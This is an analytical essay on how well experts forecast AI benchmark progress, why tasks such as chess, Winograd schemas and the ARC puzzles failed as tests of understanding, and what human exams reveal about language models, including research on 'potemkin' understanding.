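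Researchers now collect forecasts specific enough to check. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published these forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%, roughly five years earlier than predicted.

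The error looks smaller when counted in problems. The set had only 15, as a reader noted in a comment on the institute's post. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a score of 14% would have meant solving about two. The problems also date from the third quarter of 2025, and the benchmark changes its problems regularly, so later scores could be lower. But the institute had found in earlier work that experts underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, so bad luck with one small test is a less likely explanation.

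A different group did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, most of them early in their careers in AI and half of them expecting machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. They predicted the best scores at the end of 2025 on five benchmarks. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems on which human experts define a score of 1, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. The other four use percentages:

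| Benchmark | Best score at the start (after OpenAI's o3 model) | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

Forecasters underestimated how well models would do on cybersecurity benchmarks and overestimated how well they would do on benchmarks for fixing software. Their predictions were less accurate outside benchmarks. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did.

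Bolder forecasts have often failed because progress was slower than predicted. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several. The AI researcher Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, in 2025, but none did. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company's system would prove theorems as competently as he could by the end of that year, but it did not. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "mostly false", and remarks that uneven abilities make it difficult to judge. Other forecasts were only slightly early. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, projected a certain score on computer use for August 2025, and according to *Checking in on AI-2027*, a system passed it on 3 October.

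### Whether experts get the order right

A forecaster can be wrong about when models will be able to do certain tasks and still be right about which ones they will do first. The order matters more for this report, because predicting it correctly would suggest that the forecaster knows something about what the tasks require.

Forecasters in Epoch's survey expected final scores to be highest on SWE-bench Verified, followed by Cybench, OSWorld and FrontierMath. They were right except that Cybench finished about one point above SWE-bench Verified. But the four benchmarks were already in the predicted order when the survey opened, so copying the existing ranking would have predicted the final order just as well.

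Predicting which scores would rise most is a better test, but the result depends on which starting scores are used. When gains are measured from the scores before o3, the forecasters expected Cybench to gain the least, but it gained the second most. When gains are measured from the scores after o3, they correctly ranked OSWorld first and Cybench second. The survey's organisers updated the starting scores several weeks after it opened, so different forecasters worked from different numbers.

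Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) offers a more direct test. In January 2026 the blog's author chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, giving the easier ones about an 80% chance of being done by the end of the year and the harder ones about 20%. The author scored them on 13 August:

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a typical ten-year-old: done | Slay the Spire 2, like a top player after 50 hours: not done |
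| Logistics | A child's birthday party: unclear | A wedding with 100 guests: far from done |
| Video | A fairly coherent four-minute film: close | A film of festival standard, over ten minutes long: not done |
| Designing games | A two-hour visual novel of low quality: probably done | A ten-hour text adventure of high quality: not done |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | A paper fit for a top journal: the mathematics arguably done, the writing in doubt |

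Within each area, no harder task was done before its easier partner. This order was easy to predict. For example, a wedding involves nearly everything that a birthday party does, and more.

Ranking tasks across different areas takes judgement, and the forecast got that ranking wrong. The author thought AI was far more likely to organise a birthday party than to produce publishable mathematics. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, with proofs or counterexamples verified by formal checking programs, but the author knew of no birthday party that an AI had organised from start to finish. The author writes that organising a party "feels like it really should be super easy right now", because every component seems to be there.

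One person wrote this list of ten tasks and scored them with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol. The party may also be a poor test of ability, since perhaps nobody has thought it worth the trouble and expense to set an AI up to do it. Still, the result fits with what Zhou and colleagues found about easier and harder items of the same kind. Human ideas of difficulty give a rough guide to what a model will manage first within one kind of task, but they seem to give very little guidance across tasks as different as a proof and a party.

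A larger forecast is still open. On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a bet. In Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it
- do the same for a new novel
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything
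- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write books that could win a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays that could win an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- turn arbitrary written proofs into a form that a computer can check

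If AI systems can do eight of these by the end of 2027, using around a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work for each, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even, but 54 forecasters together gave him a 17% chance, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

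A panel of judges will decide, and their verdicts on the films, novels, obituaries, legal briefs and code will depend on how they interpret words like "engaging", "cogent" and "reliably". The books and screenplays seem further off, since Planned Obsolescence still described AI agents' writing as poor in August 2026. Settling a dozen open questions in mathematics is impressive but falls short of a discovery that changes a whole science.

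The bet's wording matters a lot for video games. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 after months of play, and Fable finished a related game in June in about 50 hours. Both games are old and have many written guides, but the bet is about almost any new game. In one project on Slay the Spire, agents with software built specially for the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one.

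AI may be closer to converting proofs than to learning a new video game. AI agents already produce proofs that checking programs accept, although the bet requires success on all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Marcus and Brundage say that four of their tasks might be expected of ordinary adults and that four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. If those labels follow the order of the list, the video game task is one of the ordinary ones and converting proofs is one of the hardest, yet AI may well convert proofs first.

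## Tests designed to need understanding: from chess to ARC

Some researchers have named tasks that, in their view, no machine could do without understanding something or being intelligent in general. This is a stronger claim than a forecast of which tasks machines will do first, because someone can make such a forecast without any view about what the tasks require. Most of these researchers noticed what knowledge people use to do a task, could think of no other way to do it, and concluded that a machine would need that knowledge too. People who give language models law exams often reason the same way. Machines have since done well on four of the best-known tasks that the researchers named.

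### Translation and chess

In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used a short story to argue that machines could never translate well without human help. In the story, Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing instrument or a playpen, and many languages have different words for the two, so a translator has to choose. Readers choose the playpen because they know roughly how big toy boxes and both kinds of pen are. A program with only a dictionary and a grammar could not tell which meaning is right. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable" program could make the choice, because it would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and he dismissed that idea as "utterly chimerical".

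He argued that good translation requires knowledge of the world and that no machine could have enough of it. Language models now translate ordinary prose well and usually get "pen" right, so his forecast failed. It is less clear whether he was wrong about what translation requires, because language models train on encyclopedias and much other text about boxes, children and pens, and may have succeeded by acquiring something like the knowledge he thought out of reach. Researchers later called problems like translation "AI-complete", meaning that a machine would need all of human intelligence to solve one.

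Playing chess well seemed to require a more general intelligence. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. He imagined it getting bored with chess and asking to talk about poetry.

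IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It searched about 200 million positions a second and could only play chess. Nobody credits it with general intelligence, so it clearly refutes Hofstadter's claim. Newell, Shaw and Simon had been more careful. They said they saw no sign of a trick that was to human thought what the wheel is to the leg, very effective but nothing like our own method, but they allowed that someone might find one, and fast search turned out to be that trick.

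The statements from 1958 and 1979 suggest that people once thought chess was essential to building an intelligent machine. However, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) write in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that people did not think this about chess, checkers or Go.

### Winograd schemas

Most people are bad at chess, but that doesn't make them less intelligent. Hector Levesque, a Canadian AI researcher, looked instead for something nearly everyone does without effort. He wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and tries to tell whether it is human. Programs can do well by being evasive, and judges disagree about who has won. In 2010 he proposed a test he thought would be trivial to mark and hard to cheat on.

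Levesque started from a sentence in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators, although the grammar is the same. Readers must therefore be using what they know about councils, permits and violence. Levesque called a pair of sentences like this a Winograd schema, and he and his colleagues set six conditions that a good one must meet, most of them meant to block a particular shortcut.

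| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The two sentences are identical except for one or two words | Any clue in the shared words points to the same answer both times |
| Each sentence has two noun phrases and a pronoun | There are two possible answers, so guessing scores 50% |
| The pronoun refers to a different noun phrase in each sentence | A clue that points to the same answer both times must be wrong once |
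| Simple facts about which words can go together do not give the answer | Rules out "The women stopped taking the pills because they were [pregnant/carcinogenic]", since pills cannot be pregnant |
| Simple word frequency does not give the answer | Rules out "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so [fast/slow]", since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together |
| Both sentences sound natural and are easy to understand | Makes the test fair, because people can do it without noticing any ambiguity |

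The best-known schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", with "small" as the alternative to "large". A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun answers "the suitcase" both times and is right only for "small", while one that always picks the subject of the sentence answers "the trophy" and is right only for "large". The organisers choose at random which of the two sentences goes into the test, so either program would score 50% on average.

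Knowing which adjectives go with which nouns doesn't help, since trophies and suitcases can both be large or small. If "large suitcase" is more common than "large trophy", a program that relies on phrase counts will pick the suitcase when the trophy is right. A reader gets both sentences right by knowing that an object won't fit in a container if the object is too large or the container too small.

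Kocijan and colleagues point out that that piece of knowledge applies widely, for example when people pour milk into a bottle or cut an article to a word limit. The challenge's creators believed that a system able to reason with such knowledge would also know much more.

For several years they seemed to have chosen well. At the only competition, in 2016, six systems attempted 60 pronoun problems in a qualifying round. These problems came from existing texts such as children's novels and had no twin sentences. The best system got 35 right (58%), and the others mostly did no better than chance. Nuance had offered $25,000 for a system that came close to people's accuracy of 92–96%. It withdrew the prize in 2018 because no system had managed this, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield, 2023).

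AI systems succeeded the following year. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another team had reached 90.1%. Both teams used pre-trained language models. A common way to use such a model is to put each noun in the pronoun's place and choose the sentence to which the model assigns the higher probability. Developers also gave the best systems extra training on pronoun problems.

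### What the creators thought had gone wrong

Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern developed the challenge with Levesque and helped write the 2022 account of its defeat, which is unusually frank about their mistakes. One was assuming that anybody could check whether a schema met the conditions. Anyone can see that two sentences differ by one word, but it is much harder to be sure that word frequency won't give the answer, because that depends on which texts one counts. The original plan was to count Google results, but these vary from user to user and change over time. As far as Kocijan and colleagues know, nobody ever tested whether ordinary readers fail to notice the ambiguity.

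Good schemas were also hard to write. Davis managed about three an hour, and the public collection never grew beyond 285 sentences. Other researchers went through 273 of them and found 37 that simple word patterns could solve. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, the owner has to get it repaired, and the reader must say what "it" is. Word patterns are enough to pick the roof, because people often talk about repairing roofs and hardly ever about repairing trees.

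These 37 sentences cannot explain the result on their own. A system that scores 90.1% has answered about 246 of the 273 correctly. If it got all 37 right by word association, it still got 209 of the other 236 right, or 89%. The remaining sentences may contain subtler patterns that no human reader would spot. Kocijan and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis in which Elazar and others attributed the high scores to lax scoring, leftover patterns in the sentences, and knowledge the models had picked up from their enormous training data. Scores fell significantly when Elazar's team corrected for these.

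The larger disappointment was that models succeeded at the task without gaining common sense. A model that picked the right noun in the trophy sentence might be unable to use the same fact for anything except resolving pronouns, and language models of the time still gave nonsensical answers to everyday questions. Kocijan and colleagues concluded that they had been wrong to think the task required common sense just because people use it. They had considered making systems explain their answers, but decided against it because nobody knew how to mark the explanations.

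Hofstadter predicted some of this in an email to Davis in February 2011, writing that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it without any understanding. He liked Winograd's sentence but thought it was one type of example among thousands. He wrote that a prize would attract engineers looking for tricks, and that none of them would go on to the deeper problem of what understanding language is.

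Kocijan and colleagues say that his prediction turned out to be right, but that seems to me true of only half of it, so the two halves should be considered separately.

He was right that success would not settle the question of understanding. But general-purpose language models with some extra training solved the schemas, not programs that relied on a narrow trick, and later models of the same kind write essays and computer programs.

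This is the basis of a reply to the creators' pessimism. Some of what Elazar and others call leakage is knowledge. If a model has learned from its training text that large things do not fit into small containers, it has some of what the schemas were meant to test. (The complaint about leakage is stronger where the training text contained the test sentences.) Kocijan and colleagues come close to granting this when they allow that a model may "know" the fact for the purpose of resolving pronouns. On this reading, the schemas did require some knowledge of the world, and the mistake was to expect that a system with a little of it would have a lot, as a person would.

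The evidence that the knowledge was so narrow is also old. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that the 2021 analysis covered only models with extra training on labelled examples. Today's chatbots answer written questions about containers in almost any form. But GPT-6 Astra did badly on the set of picture questions that includes judging whether a car will fit between parked cars, so a model that does well with sentences about fitting may still do badly with pictures.

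### Novelty and the ARC puzzles

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that skill at any fixed task, such as chess, is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough practice or built-in knowledge. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) summarises his definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires a new skill from limited experience of the task. Roughly, his formula divides how hard it was to generalise to the task by the knowledge and experience the system had. If two programs with the same built-in knowledge play chess equally well, one after a hundred games and the other after a million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

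A test of intelligence in this sense has to use tasks that are new to whoever takes it. Chollet's attempt at such a test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles later renamed ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are supposed to need only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count.

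*PotARCin* describes a simple example. Each starting grid has three rows of three cells, with one grey cell in each row, and each finished grid has three rows of solid colour. Comparing the pairs shows that the colour of a row depends on where its grey cell was. Suppose that left means red, middle means yellow and right means green. A new grid then works out like this:

| Row in the new grid | Row in the answer |
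|---|---|
| black, black, grey | green, green, green |
| grey, black, black | red, red, red |
| black, grey, black | yellow, yellow, yellow |

An answer counts only if all nine cells are right. But the examples do not strictly determine the rule. Another researcher wrote a program to generate more puzzles of this type, and it also allows wider grids, with each row divided into three regions. That version of the rule fits the examples too, but a solver who has seen only three-by-three grids has little reason to think of it. Solving ARC puzzles therefore depends partly on sharing the designers' sense of which rule is natural.

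ARC went unsolved for about five years. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 competition that offered $600,000 to any program that scored above 85% on hidden puzzles. The best program scored about 54%. Soon afterwards, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on a different hidden set, and 88% when it reasoned for longer. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of similar puzzles, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

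ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games that have no instructions. Players must find out by trying things what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score for each level depends on how many actions the player needs:

> score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A model that finishes a level in 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets only 1% for that level. All the leading models scored below 1% at launch, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Each of the 135 games had been solved by at least one person, but a typical person would not necessarily get full marks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

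Models improved quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol held the record with 7.8% until Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In September GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmarks.

### Two scores for one model

The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. OpenAI had already investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly and found that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

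ARC Prize tested Astra in two setups. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, it keeps its hidden reasoning between actions, and the software condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
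| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Much of the apparent inability to learn the games was an inability to remember them. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9%, reported in OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness.

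Which score matters depends on the kind of system being tested. People playing the games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so it seems fair to let a machine do so too. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. His distinction makes sense because engineers who build a harness can do much of the understanding themselves. This evidently happened with a hand-built harness that took Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on a game the engineers knew, since the model scored 0% on an unfamiliar one.

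Astra's result also refuted ARC Prize's prediction, made before launch, that AI would need many more actions than people even on games it could solve. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize calls this a milestone but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

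It is also unclear how new the games still are to the models. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public and could have trained it on similar games, though nobody has shown that it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Before making a move, it stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics, but it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

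### Right answers by unintended rules

A high score on ARC puzzles could also come from finding rules that work but have little to do with the ideas the puzzles were built around. Beger and colleagues tested for this on 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a simpler collection based on 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". They asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for the rule as well as the finished grid. They judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong, and compared the results with rules people had written in an earlier study.

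The models receive each grid as a table of numbers, with an arbitrary number for each colour. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fits the examples by coincidence, but it gave the wrong answer on the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude looked for the values that occur least often and took the second smallest, which happened to be right.

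When o3 could also run code, it got 75.6% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure was about the same for Gemini, about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people.

The human figure is uncertain because about another 19% of the rules behind people's correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those rules were unintended, which is unlikely, the human figure would be about 26%. People also saw pictures where the models saw numbers, and nobody has tested whether people given numbers would take the same shortcuts. The rule a model writes down may also differ from what it did, though the grids matched the stated rules in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked.

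A separate test supports the idea that models rely on the numbers. When the researchers replaced the digits with symbols such as "?" and "&", GPT-5.2's average score on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles fell from 79% to 65%. The symbols carry the same information, so the change should barely affect the score of a solver that reasoned about shapes and colours. The researchers call this experiment preliminary.

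Low scores can mislead as well. When o3 received the puzzles as pictures, it got only 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40%, so it had often found the rule but failed to apply it correctly.

In *PotARCin*, Beger and colleagues tested whether five models newer than these 2025 ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, could use a puzzle's rule in ways other than solving the puzzle. After seeing the examples, a model had to write a program for the rule, sort valid pairs of grids from invalid ones, invent a pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a finished grid. The three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic solved 84–89% of the ordinary puzzles, but none of the five models passed all five extra tests on more than 58% of them. On 50 newly written puzzles, the models passed all five tests on 1–8% of the puzzles.

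Some of this drop is arithmetic, since a solver that passes each of five unrelated tests 90% of the time will pass all five only 59% of the time. The researchers also retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different tests, compared with 20.2% of trials with one kind of test repeated five times. Most of these failures therefore look like general unreliability rather than a specific inability to use the rule in a new way. There is no human score for the five tests together, so it isn't clear how far behind people the models are.

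Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested consistency more directly by giving models 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten new grids that follow the same rule. The best model got an average of 63.5% of individual grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. We would expect someone who had grasped the rule to do better, since the ten grids differ only in details. However, the study covered only models that anyone can download, which are weaker than Astra or Opus 5.

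### Where the four cases differ

All four arguments started from how people do the task, and none ruled out every other feasible way of doing it. Levesque came closest, by setting conditions that excluded the shortcuts he and his colleagues could think of.

Some of the machines that succeeded are better counterexamples than others. Deep Blue is a clear one, because its makers knew how it worked and it plainly had no general intelligence. Translation and Winograd schemas are harder cases, because the machines that succeeded at them are language models, and people dispute whether those understand anything. In ARC, the unintended rules show that a solver can get some puzzles right without the intended idea, but not that it could get nearly all of them right that way.

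Bar-Hillel and Levesque each pointed to particular knowledge that a task needed, whereas Chollet's criterion for ARC is that the task should be new to the solver. The same puzzle can therefore be a good test for one model and a poor one for another, depending on what each has already seen. Designers can respond by writing new puzzles, which is impossible with a fixed game like chess.

ARC Prize designs each new version to measure what current AI still cannot do, so a low score at launch is weak evidence for any theory of what the games require. Its forecast about the number of actions was a better test of its ideas because it could prove false, and it did within about six months.

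## What passing a human exam shows about a model

Many benchmarks for language models use questions from exams written for people, including medical exams and the Advanced Placement (AP) exams that American high-school students take. These exams work well for people even though they are short. A game theory exam might include only ten of the thousands of possible questions, but a student who gets all ten right can usually answer most of the others.

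Ten questions are enough because people misunderstand things in a few regular ways. A haiku, for example, is a three-line poem of five, seven and five syllables. If a pupil thinks the middle line has eight, every haiku they write will contain the same mistake, and one well-chosen question will reveal it. Teachers know the common mistakes in their subject and write questions to catch them. Whether those questions also work for a language model depends on whether it makes the same mistakes.

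### Keystones and potemkins

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, make this argument precise. They start with the set X of all pieces of text that are relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples of a haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function that gives each piece of text a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it does not:

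> f: X → {0, 1}

One interpretation, f\*, is correct. Let H be the set of all interpretations that people might have, including the correct one and every human misunderstanding. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that:

> if f is in H, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who answers every keystone question correctly must have understood the concept, because no human misunderstanding gives the right answer to all of them.

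Suppose pupils misunderstand haiku in only three ways, and a teacher can ask them whether each of four poems is a haiku. The last row of the table adds an imaginary machine.

| Interpretation | 5-7-5 syllables, about a tax return | 6-6-5, about snow | 5-8-5, about snow | Four-line rhyme about a frog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | no | no | no |
| Pupil who thinks the middle line has eight syllables | no | no | yes | no |
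| Pupil who thinks any three lines with 17 syllables will do | yes | yes | no | no |
| Pupil who thinks the poem must also be about nature | no | no | no | no |
| Machine that is correct except that it accepts any poem about a frog | yes | no | no | yes |

The first two poems together identify the correct pupil. Only that pupil and the one who counts to 17 accept the poem about the tax return, and the one who counts to 17 also wrongly accepts the 6-6-5 poem.

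The machine passes this test too. It might have picked up its odd rule from text in which frogs and haiku often appear together, since one of the most famous haiku is about a frog. Only its answer about the last poem reveals the mistake, and a teacher has no reason to ask about that poem, because every pupil gets it right, including the three who have misunderstood. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "potemkin", after the fake Potemkin villages, for a model's wrong use of a concept when it has answered the keystone questions correctly.

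Their main result is that keystones are valid tests for language models if the models' possible interpretations are the same as people's. A weaker condition would be enough, namely that models have no misunderstandings that people lack, or that any extra ones lead to a wrong answer on the keystone. But some limit on the possible misunderstandings is necessary. Without one, a test would have to include every piece of text in X, because a model could be wrong about any single piece the test left out and right about everything else.

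An exam's construct validity, or how well it measures the ability it is said to measure, therefore depends on who takes it. Mitchell gives another example in The Yale Review: designers of human exams assume that the test-taker has not memorised large parts of the internet.

An exam can still predict how a model will do on more questions of the same kind. A model that gets 95% on a random sample of AP questions should get about 95% on another sample. The potemkin argument matters only when someone uses that score to judge what else the model can do, such as applying the concepts at work.

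### Defining a concept and using it

To find out how common potemkins are, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. For each concept, the keystone was a single question asking for a definition, which the models answered correctly 94.2% of the time.

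The models then had to use the concepts in three ways. Classification meant determining whether something was an example of the concept, for instance whether two words were a slant rhyme (a near rhyme). Generation meant writing an example that met extra conditions, such as including the word "gravity". Editing meant changing an example so that it did or did not fit the concept, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

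The potemkin rate is the share of these answers that were wrong, counting only concepts the model had defined correctly. For classification, the researchers doubled this share. Guessing on yes-or-no questions gets half of them wrong, so a rate of 1 after doubling means the model did no better than chance.

| Task | Published potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | about 28% |
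| Generation | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the doubling for making the numbers look bigger and harder to interpret. The criticism is fair for classification, but the post also halves the rates for generation and editing, which the researchers had not doubled. Models got 40% of those tasks wrong.

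The post's other objections are stronger. One is that students can memorise a definition without being able to use it, so a definition may not be a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues partly concede this, since they would not trust a student who recited the quadratic formula until they saw the student apply it. They therefore simulated longer keystones, made of a definition plus several correct classifications, and found that passing these made models only modestly more likely to answer all ten further questions correctly. But getting all ten right is a demanding standard. A model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, would meet it only 35% of the time.

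Another objection is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. The researchers judged that people who understood the concepts would not fail as the models did, and they supported this with selected examples, some of which are convincing. For instance, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not.

Other tasks were much harder. When models had to generate examples from game theory, they failed about 71% of the time on average, compared with about 16% for psychological biases. One game theory task was to construct a game in which the players' best strategy is to choose at random and one player picks the first action with a specified probability. Plenty of students could define that kind of equilibrium and still get the construction wrong, so a model doing the same isn't evidence that it misunderstands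 the concept in a non-human way.

Models did worst at classifying psychological biases, disagreeing with the official answer about 35% of the time. The examples came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists, hired through a freelancing website, judged whether each post showed a given bias, and the majority view became the official answer. In one post, a 19-year-old complains that his girlfriend hides her phone, and the psychologists had to judge whether he was too cynical about her motives. People could reasonably disagree about that, so some of the models' errors may only be disagreements with a two-to-one vote.

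The post's author still takes the results as some evidence that language models generalise badly, and guesses that people would do better. That seems right for the models tested, but they are now old. The PotARCin experiments on visual puzzles found a similar gap in models from 2026, though much of the gap looked like general unreliability.

### Models that disagree with themselves

Mancoridis and colleagues also used two automatic tests that need no human labels. In the first, each of nine models wrote five examples and five non-examples of every concept. The researchers then asked the same model, in a separate conversation, whether each one was an example. The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases overall (half the reported score, because the paper doubles the rate). GPT-4o did so in 32% of cases, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, did so in fewer than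 2%.

The second test starts with exam questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. When a model answers one correctly, it has to write five more questions about the same concept and answer them. The same model then marks the answers without being told that they are its own. It also marks versions to which it has deliberately added a subtle mistake, because otherwise a model that marked every answer correct would get a perfect score.

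In one case, Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but later marked that answer wrong.

The researchers argue that such disagreements give a lower bound on how often models misunderstand. A model that rejects its own answer has made a mistake, either in answering or, as Claude did, in marking a right answer wrong. The figure is only a lower bound because the test misses wrong answers that the model then approves.

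The published lower bound of 0.62 is also a doubled figure. The argument shows only that at least 31% of cases contain a mistake. Doubling that number requires assuming that models guess when they do not understand, and so agree with themselves by chance about half the time.

It is also a lower bound on mistakes of every kind, not just non-human misunderstandings. Under the marking instructions, the model had to reject any answer whose reasoning was not completely correct, so an arithmetic slip would count. A teacher who wrote five questions, answered them and marked the answers a month later would presumably disagree with himself sometimes, but nobody has measured how often.

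The two tests can also rank models differently. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, contradicted itself about its own examples less often than the simpler DeepSeek-V3 (2% against about 7%), but disagreed with its own answers more often when marking them (25% against 19%).

### Knowing when a method applies

People who understand a method usually know when to use it. Most adults who notice that 98 is close to 100 will work out 98 × 14 as 1,400 − 28, but will not try this with 73 × 14. *SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can tell such cases apart.

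The 4,800 multiple-choice problems came from 400 templates. Each template used numbers of four lengths, with three versions at each length: one where a quick method works well, one where it helps a little, and a control where it does not help. Because the versions differ only in their numbers, a difference in results should come from the quick method and not from the wording.

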